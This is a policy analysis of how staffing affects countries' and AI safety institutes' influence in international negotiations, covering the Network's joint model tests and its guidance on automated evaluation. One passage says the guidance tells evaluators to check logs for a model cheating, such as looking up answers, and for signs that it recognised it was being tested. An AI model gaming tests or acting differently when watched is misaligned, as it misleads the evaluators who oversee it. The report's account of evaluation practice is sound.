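When the survey asked negotiators which reform would most improve their country's performance, 43 of the 56 answers still concerned the negotiating team. Fourteen people asked for more training, 11 for additional staff with the right skills, and seven for action on turnover and retention. Only five mentioned better ways to use limited bargaining power. In reply to another question, four respondents said the quality of staff mattered more than the number.

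However, Martinez and colleagues cite a more direct test, a 2012 analysis by the political scientist Florian Weiler. He found that delegation size did not significantly predict bargaining success in the climate talks when he left national income out of the analysis. This is surprising because larger delegations usually come from richer countries, so leaving out income should have made delegation size look more important than it was. Size may still have an effect, since bargaining success is hard to measure and measurement errors could hide it.

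### Would powerful countries have influence anyway?

The United States sent an average of 25 people to the online IPCC sessions, more than any other country, and was among the three countries that spoke most. With a delegation of five, it might still have spoken often, because it would still have had its scientists, diplomats and economic influence.

The main problem with nearly all the evidence on delegation size and influence is that rich and powerful countries can afford to send more people, and other countries have reasons to listen to them however many they send. Delegation size and influence would therefore rise together even if the extra delegates had no effect.

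A similar problem arises because some countries care more than others about the outcome. An oil exporter may send a large delegation to a climate summit and also resist an agreement more stubbornly than a country with less at stake. If it gets its way, its stubbornness may explain the result better than the size of its delegation. *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?*, an article on delegations from 1993 to 2016, suggests that delegation size is a source of inequality between the Assembly's members, but differences in size could just as well result from inequalities that exist anyway.

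The table shows which outcome each of the main studies measured and how it dealt with national power.

| Study | Material | Outcome measured | Treatment of wealth and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya and Schofield | Climate summits, 1995–2015 | Attendance | Examines resources as a cause of delegation size, but doesn't test influence |
| Martinez and colleagues | Climate summits, 2000–2018 | Attendance | Compares countries by income group |
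| Klöck and Castro | 112 small countries at 54 climate meetings | Attendance and make-up of delegations | Separates developed from developing countries, without a full control for wealth |
| Bayer and colleagues | IPCC approval sessions | Attendance and speaking | Compares changes over time for attendance, but compares different countries for speaking |
| Bayer and Crippa | Written comments on IPCC drafts | Attempts to change the text | Studies national interests as a cause of comments |
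| Jones and Deere Birkbeck | Over 80 negotiators from 30 small states | Results, as negotiators saw them | Covers only small states, so it can't compare them with powerful ones |

Bayer and colleagues account best for countries' lasting advantages, but only in their analysis of attendance. That analysis looks at changes within the same group of countries, so these advantages largely cancel out. The United States was powerful in both rounds, for example, so its power alone can't explain why its delegation grew when the meetings moved online. The advantages don't cancel out in the analysis of speaking. Its finding on time zones is somewhat more reliable than the rest, because a government can choose the size of its delegation but not its country's location.

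To measure properly how delegation size affects results, researchers would need delegations that grew for reasons unrelated to wealth or interest. For example, a travel fund could pay for an extra delegate from countries picked by lottery, and researchers could compare those countries with the ones not picked. There seems to be no such study. Martinez and colleagues suggest that the rapid growth of poorer countries' delegations could serve as a "natural experiment", since those delegations grew much faster than the countries' wealth. But the countries that sent more people may also have become more interested in the talks, and researchers would still have to measure how successful those countries were.

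There is strong evidence that larger delegations help countries follow negotiations, and fairly good evidence that they help countries speak in them. The evidence that they also improve outcomes comes mainly from negotiators' own accounts. These accounts deserve some weight, because a country that isn't in the room can hardly object to bad wording. But nobody knows how much a country gains from a tenth delegate, and the gain may be small.

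### How do small teams compensate?

The approach that takes the least staff time is to choose a few issues and ignore the rest. Diplomats from small states often say they work this way at the UN. One country with seven diplomats there concentrated on climate change and left most other subjects alone. Small teams may have an advantage on the issues they choose, since Panke found that small states can act faster and more flexibly than large ones, presumably because fewer people have to agree on a position.

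Choosing issues only works if the government knows which matter most to it, and a fairly high proportion of the negotiators whom Jones and Deere Birkbeck studied had no clearly defined priorities. Other countries decide the issues a government skips, and it may not notice that one of them was important until the text is final.

Small countries also join coalitions. Large groups can use their combined votes, while smaller groups have to persuade other countries with arguments, according to the University of Freiburg article on Panke's work. A coalition can make a small country more prominent. Uruguay spoke more in the General Assembly in 2009 than expected for its size, partly because it spoke for the South American trade bloc Mercosur.

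Members of a coalition have to negotiate with one another before they negotiate with everyone else, and a small team can spend much of its time on that first negotiation. Some of the trade negotiators also warned that the members with the most staff may dominate the group's position. A country that joins because it has few experts may then end up supporting another member's priorities. Climate coalitions have multiplied since 2005, and Martinez and colleagues note that taking part in more of them requires more coordination, with no clear evidence of better results.

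A third method is to send people with long experience. Klöck and Castro counted the earlier climate meetings each delegate had attended and averaged the counts for the most experienced quarter of each delegation. The delegations with the highest averages had only a handful of people, some of whom had attended almost every meeting since the talks began. Among developing countries, average experience fell once a delegation had more than about ten members.

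But the smallest delegations also varied most. If a country's only delegate retires and a newcomer takes over, the delegation's experience falls to zero. Researchers attribute Saudi Arabia's unusual influence in the climate talks partly to a skilful lead negotiator who attended for many years. A ministry that depends on such a person can't easily move them to other work, and it may have nobody ready to replace them when they leave.

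Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands also kept their whole teams together, spending heavily to send the same negotiators and support staff to every session. In one survey of island negotiators, two thirds said being unable to attend all the meetings had affected their negotiating position "a lot". Klöck and Castro found that smaller delegations from developing countries generally had a higher share of people who had attended the previous meeting, most clearly at the summits. They found no clear pattern for developed countries.

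Part of that pattern is arithmetic. If a country always sends the same three experts, they make up 75% of a delegation of four, but only 15% once the country adds 16 newcomers. Measured continuity drops sharply, although the country has just as many experienced people as before. So the figures show that many small delegations keep their people, but they don't show that small delegations have more experienced negotiators than large ones.

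The last method is to borrow experts from universities, think tanks, consultancies or campaign groups. Klöck and Castro found some one-person delegations that consisted entirely of an outside expert, especially at interim sessions. In developed countries' delegations, outside experts made up no more than 10% of members on average. The poorest countries and small island states used the most, particularly when they had around ten government delegates. Many very small delegations had few or no outside experts, so this help doesn't always go where staff are scarcest. However, delegation lists may miss some outside support, because think tanks often support a whole coalition and register through its chair.

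Borrowed experts may have other loyalties. In the climate talks, some work for different countries at different meetings, and one researcher has called them "mercenary negotiators". Jones and Deere Birkbeck found a more serious conflict of interest in Ghana, where the British government paid for long-term consultants inside the trade ministry while also being on the opposing side in trade talks. The consultants' advice may have been honest, but a Ghanaian minister had good reason to wonder whether it was.

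Borrowed experts also take their knowledge with them when they leave. Ghana received many such projects, but its performance in trade talks remained weak. In the survey, small states' negotiators put more donor assistance last when asked which changes at home would most help their country.

It isn't clear that any of the last three methods makes up for a small delegation. Klöck and Castro studied which countries used them but did not measure influence, and they describe their work as a first exploration. Tarlea, Castro and colleagues, in *Who participates in UN Climate Negotiations?*, plan to test whether experience and continuity make small delegations more active. Their index combines speeches, written submissions, leadership roles and press briefings from 1995 to 2023. This would clearly improve on counting delegates, but it would still measure participation, and a country can participate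 actively without influencing the outcome.

### What carries over to the institutes?

Nearly all these studies concern countries that have their own seat and often a vote. An AI safety institute is one agency within a country, so the comparison is rather loose. The US centre may have few staff, like a delegation from Tuvalu, but the United States will have influence over an AI agreement whether or not the centre sends anyone.

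The risk for a powerful country is that its delegation will use that influence badly. For example, it might insist on a test and get it into the text because nobody in the delegation knows that the test doesn't detect the danger. This would not count as a failure in any of the studies, because the country attended, spoke and got the wording it asked for.

The closest equivalent to an institute in this research may be the ministry at home that sends delegates their instructions. Delegates whose governments can't work out a position in time stay silent. An institute could help prevent this by answering a negotiator's technical question the same day, even if it never sends anyone abroad.

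Small states' habit of focusing on a few issues should work well for AI safety institutes, and may even be easier for them because their subject is already narrow. Sending the same people to successive negotiations also seems sensible, though short "tours of duty" make it harder. The Network's small size may help too, because countries tend to speak more in small organisations.

In negotiations on technical subjects, a small team of experts may achieve more than a large team of generalists. The IPCC is the best example, because its summaries have to agree with the scientific reports behind them. But a country needs economic resources and long-term investment in research to become an influential member of the IPCC, according to a 2024 article from Aberystwyth University, so rich countries will usually have the experts. This favours the UK institute, with its large technical team, over a new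 institute that still has to find its first ten experts.

Expertise may also matter before the talks begin. Bayer and Crippa list AI among the technical fields in which international organisations depend on governments for specialist knowledge, which gives those governments a chance to influence the information everyone else uses. An institute that supplies most of the test results for an international report could affect a later negotiation without sending a delegate. Other countries might reasonably object if they can't check the results.

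The evidence on online meetings applies most directly to AI safety institutes, because time zones affect their staff as well as diplomats. Australia, Japan and South Korea had some of the worst hours at the online IPCC sessions, and all three belong to the Network. If its meetings follow European office hours, more experts from these countries may join but still contribute little. Written comments partly solve this, since an expert in Canberra can write them during the day. For a small institute, one careful set of comments on a draft is probably more useful than several people listening to a call in the middle of the night.

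## What have the institutes agreed so far, and did capacity matter?

Between November 2024 and July 2026, the members of the Network ran three joint tests of AI models and agreed on one detailed piece of guidance, a non-binding 20-page document on automated testing. Staff and expertise probably influenced which members led the tests and supplied the material for the guidance, but politics seems to have mattered more in the choice of subject.

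### From San Francisco to Seoul

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Experts from the ten members met AI developers, academics and scientists from other governments. According to NIST, the members chose four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and global inclusion. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Probably no government would object to any of these criteria, and the members still had to work out what they meant in practice.

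They also outlined a research agenda on AI-generated content, such as faked images used for fraud, and announced more than $11 million for it. About $7 million came from the American, Australian and South Korean governments, and the rest from foundations and an industry-backed fund. The total includes only the first year of South Korea's four-year pledge.

A second joint test followed in Paris in February 2025, when France hosted the AI Action Summit. It isn't clear which officials attended or whether they decided anything else.

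In July 2025 the directors met in Vancouver alongside ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists nine of the ten members as present, all except Kenya. The department's group photograph includes Mark Latonero, whom the US institute had put in charge of international engagement. He was therefore still attending Network meetings after the institute became CAISI. The Network published the full research agenda on AI-generated content, which Australia and Canada had led, and the results of a third joint test.

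The US centre hosted the next meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, alongside another machine-learning conference. The members renamed the Network there and made the UK its coordinator. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement and five open questions from their discussions. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, report how uncertain the results are, and check whether a model behaves differently in other languages. These rules are sensible, but a careful evaluator would probably have followed most of them already.

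The members planned to meet again that month at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi to compare experiences and agree on priorities. The announcement came before the meeting, so it doesn't include the outcome.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, again alongside ICML, with industry leaders and civil society organisations. The meeting coincided with the completion of the guidance on automated testing. The members said they would next work on further guidance, especially on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools.

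All the meetings after San Francisco took place around a conference or summit that many attendees would have gone to anyway. This probably helps the smaller members, because one trip covers both events.

### What did the joint tests find?

In a joint test, several institutes give the same models the same questions or tasks and compare the results. If the results differ, the experts can look for the cause in their methods. The Network has used these exercises mainly to improve testing, and they are less useful for judging which models are dangerous.

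American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint testing exercise, in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, use of several languages, and "closed-domain hallucinations", in which a model makes claims that the text it was given doesn't support. The main lesson was that small differences in method could change the results. Llama was convenient because anyone could download it, so the institutes didn't need special access from Meta.

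The second test covered several languages and cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the report on the language part, has chapters on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The testers examined how well the models' safeguards held in these languages and how good their refusals were. This work may be the basis for a point agreed in San Diego, that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system.

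The third test, in July 2025, was on agents. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages, and two other models judged their actions. People then checked the agents' behaviour and could consult the judges' verdicts as they worked. Consulting the verdicts saves time but may sway people towards them, which would make the automated judges look more reliable than they are.

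The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) noted that small changes in a test's design could significantly affect its results. This was much the same lesson as in the first test. In negotiations, two delegations might argue over whether a model is dangerous when their results differ because their testers used different settings.

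The members' contributions were very uneven. The United States co-led the first test but took no part in the third. It is also not among the named participants in the language part of the second. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines each member's role in the three tests, has 29 records instead of 30 and attributes the gap to the US absence from the third test. The paper must therefore count the US as a participant in the second, perhaps because of the cybersecurity part.

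Nine members took part in the third test, but only three, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity evaluations themselves. The others may have helped in ways such as translating prompts or checking answers, but a list of nine participants makes the work look more evenly shared than it was. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* therefore records who had authority over the design and whether and how each institute ran the models.

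Australia contributed to both parts of the third test before it had an institute. It relied on four outside organisations: Data61 (part of the national science agency), the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and an AI institute at the University of New South Wales. A government can therefore do useful technical work in the Network without many testers of its own if it has experts elsewhere in the country and someone to organise them.

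### The July 2026 guidance

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators, meaning people who test models for businesses or governments but didn't build them. It covers tests that a computer can mark, mostly with questions that others have already written. The AI Security Institute's summary divides the advice into four parts.

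One part covers objectives. Evaluators should write down which ability they want to measure and choose a test that measures it. A test is of little use for comparing models if the best ones all score close to full marks, or if the answers were in a model's training data.

Another, on comparability, is that evaluators should always mark different models' answers in the same way but needn't always give the models the same prompt. If the aim is to find out the most each model can do, a shared prompt that happens to suit only one of them would be misleading.

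The advice is more exact on "capability elicitation", which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model performs as well as the test requires. Evaluators should divide the questions into three separate sets, with two to five questions for a first look, typically 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. For a 200-question test, the sets might contain 4, 147 and 49 questions. If evaluators adjusted the prompts on the questions used for the final score, that score would probably overstate the model's ability.

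The last part covers running the test and finding mistakes. Evaluators should start with small runs, keep complete logs, and read some of them to see whether the model cheated, for example by looking up the answers online. They should also report any signs that the model recognised it was being tested.

The document's exclusions matter more for international talks than its advice. It doesn't cover agents in detail, and it leaves out attempts to break through a model's safeguards and studies of whether a model helps people carry out a harmful task. Governments negotiating over weapons or cyber-attacks would most want to discuss these kinds of tests. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is what a delegation would most need help with.

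### Who wrote it?

The document names no authors, so nobody outside the Network can tell whether the members with more staff wrote more of it. The UK institute had announced in February that it would lead the drafting as the Network's coordinator. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) that the country's new institute contributed. Each page of the document is marked "OFFICIAL", but both the British and Australian governments put that label on routine documents, so it does not show which country's institute did the drafting.

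The American influence is easier to trace. The Network's document refers about ten times to NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated testing that NIST had published a few months earlier. ExecutiveGov lists the draft's three areas as defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The two main sections of the Network's document have almost the same titles as the first two areas, but the third area has no section of its own.

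The Network adapted the American draft and added to it. NIST wrote mainly for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI systems, including the developers, while the Network focused on third-party evaluators and says it gives them more specific advice. The Network's document takes its division of questions into three sets from a UK institute protocol, and it refers readers to a Singaporean testing guide for help with choosing measures and checking automated markers.

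The reference list gives a rough idea of whose work the drafters used. Of its 27 entries, three come from NIST, three from the UK institute, and one from the US and UK institutes jointly. Two are from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. One is an EU code of practice, and another is an article in the journal *Science* that the EU's AI Office co-wrote, as the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) confirms. No entry was published by a government body from the other six members.

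References are a weak measure of influence, because a Japanese expert might have rewritten half a section without having published anything to cite. But the references suggest that members who already had written material could shape the text most easily, and producing such material takes staff.

### One question per member

Several members also published articles under their own names, each apparently on one of the five questions left open in San Diego. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada about what evaluators should disclose, and France about what to do when resources are limited. Canada's article links to one by the AI Office's safety unit on the risks that a test addresses. It also briefly discusses the fifth question, how flexible report templates should be, which has no article of its own.

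The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains why a good score for a model is weak evidence about a product built on it. A model that invents historical facts can do more harm in a product, where a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy and an agent may pay the refund. Evaluators therefore need to test the system with the same tools, memory and filters that its users will have.

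Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default. Evaluators should publish their purpose, methods and any conflicts of interest, but not material that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard. They could still share some of that material with trusted bodies such as the Network's members.

The Canadian article also gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that gets 87 right isn't necessarily better, because the two ranges overlap. A delegation that doesn't know this could easily argue at length over the four-point difference.

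The French article is the most relevant to a small institute. The AI Security Institute says that INESIA, France's evaluation body, advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise to start with the decision the test is meant to inform, asking who will make it and which results would change it. INESIA recommends that they then run a quick test that uses few resources, go further only if it finds something, and state in the report what they didn't test.

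Suppose a ministry has two weeks to decide whether to support a treaty clause on cyber testing. If it would support the clause whatever a test found, the institute can skip the test and spend the time on the clause's wording. INESIA wrote this advice for evaluators, not negotiators, but it seems just as useful for choosing which meetings to attend.

The joint guidance is less definite. It cites the *Science* article on setting priorities, but still calls it an open question what evaluators with few resources should do first. One reason may be that ten governments have to agree on a joint text, while INESIA could simply publish its opinion.

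This division of work suits small institutes. A single expert can write a good article in a few weeks, and the member gets public credit for it. But the articles aren't joint positions, and a government that disagrees with one can ignore it.

### Kenya's membership without an institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Kenya nevertheless joined the Network as a founding member in 2024. Its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented it in San Francisco, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Kenya was the only African member there.

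Kenya took part in the second and third joint tests, where it presumably helped with Kiswahili, one of its official languages. In Apolitical's *Who gets to build AI*, Thigo describes his team's role as explaining what safety, security and inclusivity mean in Kenya's context. This is useful in a network of mostly rich countries, because a test in English won't reveal that a model's safeguards fail in Kiswahili.

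But Kenya isn't listed among the members at the Vancouver meeting, where the results of a test Kenya had taken part in were presented. It isn't named as a leader of any test or as the author of an article. Membership seems to have given Kenya a seat and a role in the language work, but less say over what to test and how.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* looks at all the Network's members, partly to find out whether the patterns its researchers saw in Africa come from a regional shortage of resources or from how shared testing is organised. More money would help with a shortage, but if the Network usually asks some members to design tests and others to supply languages, it would also have to change how it divides the work.

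Kenya has been more prominent in diplomacy. In December 2025 it led other countries in adopting the first global resolution on AI and environmental sustainability, at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. The article may overstate Kenya's influence, since it also says Kenya co-facilitated the UN's Global Digital Compact with Sweden, when in fact Zambia did. Still, Kenya could promote a resolution like this with diplomats and a clear aim, whereas it would have needed testers for one about how to measure a model's capabilities.

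### Standards, treaties and the UN

Outside the Network, it is much harder to connect an institute to a particular text. The OECD's entry on the UK institute mentions its work with SC 42 but doesn't name a standard or clause the institute helped write. It is also unclear whether any member has submitted the Network's guidance to that subcommittee, as Fort had hoped.

The institutes had little chance to influence the Council of Europe's convention. The Council's ministers adopted it in May 2024, when the oldest institutes were only six months old. Testers may have advised a delegation near the end, but there is no documented example of a change they made. Their absence from the record of this treaty is therefore weak evidence of whether they could help with the next one.

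The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a better test because the institutes were well established by the time it met. It took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, the same month as the Network's meeting in Seoul. According to the IPU, an international organisation of parliaments, the programme had a high-level session for governments, a part for other participants, small discussion groups and a presentation of the UN scientific panel's first report. An institute could have briefed its government or joined the discussions, but it is unclear whether any did.

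### Did capacity shape the results?

The table compares the staff figures with each member's most visible contributions. A dash in the staff column means there is no reliable figure. The EU's figure is new. A senior commissioner told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

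| Member | Staff | Joint tests | Guidance and articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 200 | Co-led the first, led part of the third | Led the drafting, according to its plan; supplied several references |
| European Union | Over 140, with over 40 on safety | Ran cybersecurity evaluations in the third | Wrote an article; supplied references |
| United States | Under 70 (inferred) | Co-led the first, absent from the third | Supplied the main model for the guidance |
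| Singapore | — | Co-led the first, led part of the third | Wrote an article; supplied references |
| Canada | — | Took part | Wrote an article |
| France | — | Took part | Wrote an article |
| Australia | — | Took part with outside organisations | Contributed to the guidance |
| Japan | — | Took part | No separate contribution identified |
| South Korea | — | Took part | No separate contribution identified |
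| Kenya | No institute | Took part | No separate contribution identified |

The two members with the most known staff did a lot of the work, and the one without an institute led none of it. This is consistent with the idea that capacity matters, but most of the staff figures are missing. A government's interest in testing may also explain both its staffing and its role, because a government that cares about testing will hire more testers and volunteer to lead more projects.

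Politics explains the Network's change of focus in 2025 better than capacity does. The UK government said the new name reflected the members' "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, and stressed that public trust was vital to adoption. The US centre was more openly political in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), where it said it took part in line with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's direction, to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and "counter authoritarian influence". It added that the members' consensus reflected many of its own efforts and that it would continue to advocate for US interests.

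Neither government gave a staff shortage as a reason. The order of events also suggests that the reasons were political. The Network's founding chair and its new coordinator had both already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names, so keeping the word in the Network's name would have been awkward.

The work also became narrower. In 2024 the members agreed to build a shared scientific basis for assessing risks. A year later in San Diego, they left open whether evaluators should use "risk models", which are descriptions of how the ability being tested could lead to harm.

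Capacity may still have contributed to this. Automated tests cost much less than studies that need hundreds of human participants, and the guidance covers them partly because new evaluators will probably start with them. These tests are also an easy subject for governments that disagree about risk. A larger drafting team might have covered agents in the same document, especially since nine members had tested agents together a year earlier.

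The other rival explanation is that countries with the leading AI companies get their way. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that these companies and research institutions give their home countries a dominant voice in technical standards and other norms. The Network's reliance on an American draft fits this explanation well, and the US centre says its contributions drew on close work with industry.

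Singapore co-led one test and led half of another, although it has no company comparable to OpenAI or Google. France, home to Mistral, one of Europe's best-known AI developers, doesn't appear as a leader in any of the three tests. Leading companies may help a country supply the guidance that others build on, but a member can evidently lead the Network's practical work without them.

The US institute chaired the Network and co-led its first test in November 2024, missed the third test in July 2025, and was hosting the other institutes again by December. Its regular budget stayed the same and the leading companies were American throughout, so neither money nor companies can explain why it missed the third test. The change of administration could, and so could the loss of staff and a director that came with it. These two explanations are hard to separate because the political change caused much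 of the disruption.

Nobody seems to have measured how an institute's staffing affects the wording of an agreed text. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* comes closest, but it records the members' roles in joint tests, not how many people they employed or whose wording made it into the final text. A study of this would need the drafts of the guidance, a record of which member proposed each change, and the number of people each institute had working on it at the time. The Network's coordinator presumably has the drafts and the record of changes.

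## Which ways of organising help a small institute, and which hinder it?

A small institute gains most from arrangements that let it use other countries' work and skip projects to which it can't contribute. Cooperation between the institutes is mostly informal, so it needs few resources and testers can deal with one another directly. But someone still has to organise the meetings and write the drafts, and in a body without its own staff that work falls to the members that can spare people. Informal arrangements also depend heavily on particular officials and can lapse when they leave.

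### Why governments choose informal bodies

Vabulas and Snidal (2020) define an informal intergovernmental organisation as one that holds regular meetings of high-level government representatives but has no treaty or permanent secretariat. The G20 is one example. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2014) argues that governments prefer this form when they need more flexibility, speed or ambiguity, or weaker enforcement. Governments often want ambiguity and weak enforcement. For example, a minister who isn't sure of getting the money for a testing programme can join an informal body and promise very little.

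Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count more than 140 such informal bodies, up from 27 in 1990, while the number of formal organisations rose only from 320 to 340. This growth doesn't show that the informal bodies work, and Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, warns that many may be poorly matched to the problems they are supposed to address.

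The Network is more like a network of officials than like the G20, because its members mostly send technical staff. *A New World Order*, a 2004 book by the legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter, made this form well known. It describes how regulators, judges and other officials deal directly with their foreign counterparts to exchange information, help one another enforce rules and make those rules more alike.

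Informal agreements suit a small institute because they take little staff time to make. Two testers can settle how to mark a model's answers on a call, whereas a treaty on the subject would need lawyers, signatures and ratification. But informal agreements are also easy to drop. If both testers leave, their successors may not know what they agreed or why, and a parliament that would have debated a treaty may never hear about the agreement.

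*Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) distinguishes between governments deciding together and governments authorising an international body to act. Informal organisations let governments decide together without creating legal obligations or handing authority to anyone. An organisation with delegated authority usually has employees who can write a draft or chase late comments, but the members of an informal body have to lend their own staff for every task.

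### Does the Network have staff, money or rules?

In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had no secretariat, no dedicated funding and no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). The paper describes the Network as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". The British and American institutes organised its meetings and passed on information, sometimes with help from other agencies such as the US State Department.

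There is no public sign that the members have since created a secretariat, a common budget or binding rules. The outcome of the governance discussion they planned for San Francisco doesn't seem to be public either.

Agencies and foundations each made their own pledges towards the $11 million for research on AI-generated content, announced at the same meeting, rather than paying into a common fund. According to NIST, the American government's $3.8 million, about a third of the total, was to come from the foreign aid agency USAID and to support wider AI work in USAID's partner countries. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, and it is unclear how much of the money researchers received. One government would have found it harder to cancel money already in a common fund, though it could still have stopped paying in.

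By default, the Network decided by consensus or "opt-in", according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank. Opting in suits a small institute because it can skip a project without blocking it. Consensus protects the institute from being outvoted, but only if it has someone who can read the draft in time to object.

The UK has been Network Coordinator since December 2025. The UK government described the job only as helping to shape efforts to measure AI rigorously. The UK AI Security Institute set out a more specific plan to lead the drafting of the joint guidance. In that plan, it called the UK coordinator "in 2026", which may mean the role lasts a year or may just be loose wording. The members don't seem to have announced a coordinator for 2027.

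Neither description gives the coordinator authority to overrule another member or demand work from it. Its influence comes mainly from organising the discussion and writing the first draft, which takes a lot of staff time. If the other nine members each sent 20 comments on a draft, and each comment took half an hour to settle, one round would take 90 hours, or about 12 working days. The UK institute, with 200 staff, could easily absorb this. Each person in a team of three would lose four days, on top of the time spent writing the draft. A small institute is therefore unlikely to volunteer as coordinator unless someone pays for help.

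The lack of formal rules has had at least one benefit. The United States was the first chair, but the members gave the UK the coordinating role at an ordinary working meeting, and the work continued. A treaty organisation might have needed an election or an amendment to make that change.

### What do the British agreements with Australia and Canada promise?

The UK signed a memorandum of understanding with Australia in 2026, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. The memorandum links the UK institute with the new Australian one. In October the UK and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership in a joint statement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer published. The table compares the two agreements.

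| Subject | UK and Australia | UK and Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Exchanges between the institutes | "Exploring" exchanges |
| Testing | Joint research on measuring, testing and managing risks | Regular exchanges on test methods, and "exploring" coordinated evaluations |
| Standards | International best practice for testing | Compatible standards, and priorities for future international ones |
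| Information | Insights into what models can do and the risks | The same subjects, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports where appropriate |

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which share intelligence.

Neither agreement seems to be legally binding. In British practice, a memorandum of understanding normally records political intentions, and governments use one when they don't want a treaty. Partners keep to such agreements because they expect to need each other again. That expectation is probably enough for sharing a test method, which takes little effort. It is a weaker guarantee for lending staff, because an institute busy with a new model can say it has nobody to spare this year.

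It is unclear whether any tester has yet moved under either agreement. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, reported that the British and American plans for cooperation already included personnel exchanges. The UK and Canada have been partners since May 2024 but are still only "exploring" such exchanges.

If an institute with 20 staff lends one tester to the UK institute in London for a year, it loses 5% of its workforce, while the UK institute loses 0.5% by lending one in return. A one-for-one swap keeps both headcounts the same, but the newcomers need time to get security clearance and learn the tools. Companies might also object to a foreign guest seeing an unreleased model, since their agreements are with the UK institute. A visitor kept away from new models would still learn how a large institute designs its tests, but would miss much of what makes London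 attractive.

Bilateral agreements also multiply quickly. If each of the Network's ten members had one with every other member, there would be 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2). Each institute would have nine partners, and meeting each of them twice a year would mean 18 meetings. A small institute should probably choose one or two partners and work with the other members through the Network.

The UK institute has the opposite problem of too many governments wanting its time. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos. She named France, Germany and Canada among the countries the UK would work with. Germany may gain the most from a direct agreement, because it takes part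 in the Network only through the EU.

Agreements between two or three governments are most useful for material that the whole Network can't handle. Adan and colleagues thought methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence. Britain's agreement with Canada takes this approach, using Five Eyes channels. Those channels don't cover France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea or the EU as a whole, so these members may learn less about the cyber and weapons tests that matter most in talks between governments.

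### Moving the US centre closer to the White House

Formally, the US centre reports to NIST and the Commerce Department. But around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to a report in The Information carried by CNA. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

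In June, administration officials including Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new executive order on testing. White House officials also had it remove an announcement about its work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources for this account. The centre continued to test models for the government.

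The plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House followed in October. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports may describe the same change, and the government has not publicly confirmed either.

There is a practical case for the change. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI, as problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown. Trump's June order didn't name the centre, so its staff might well have more influence if they worked with the president's advisers. An American delegation takes its instructions from the top of government, and a tester at the White House is more likely to see them before the delegation leaves.

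The extra money some people expect from a closer link is less certain. The White House can ask for a bigger budget, but Congress decides, and members of Congress were already asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing. Moving three leaders out of a body with fewer than 70 people could also leave the remaining staff with less direction.

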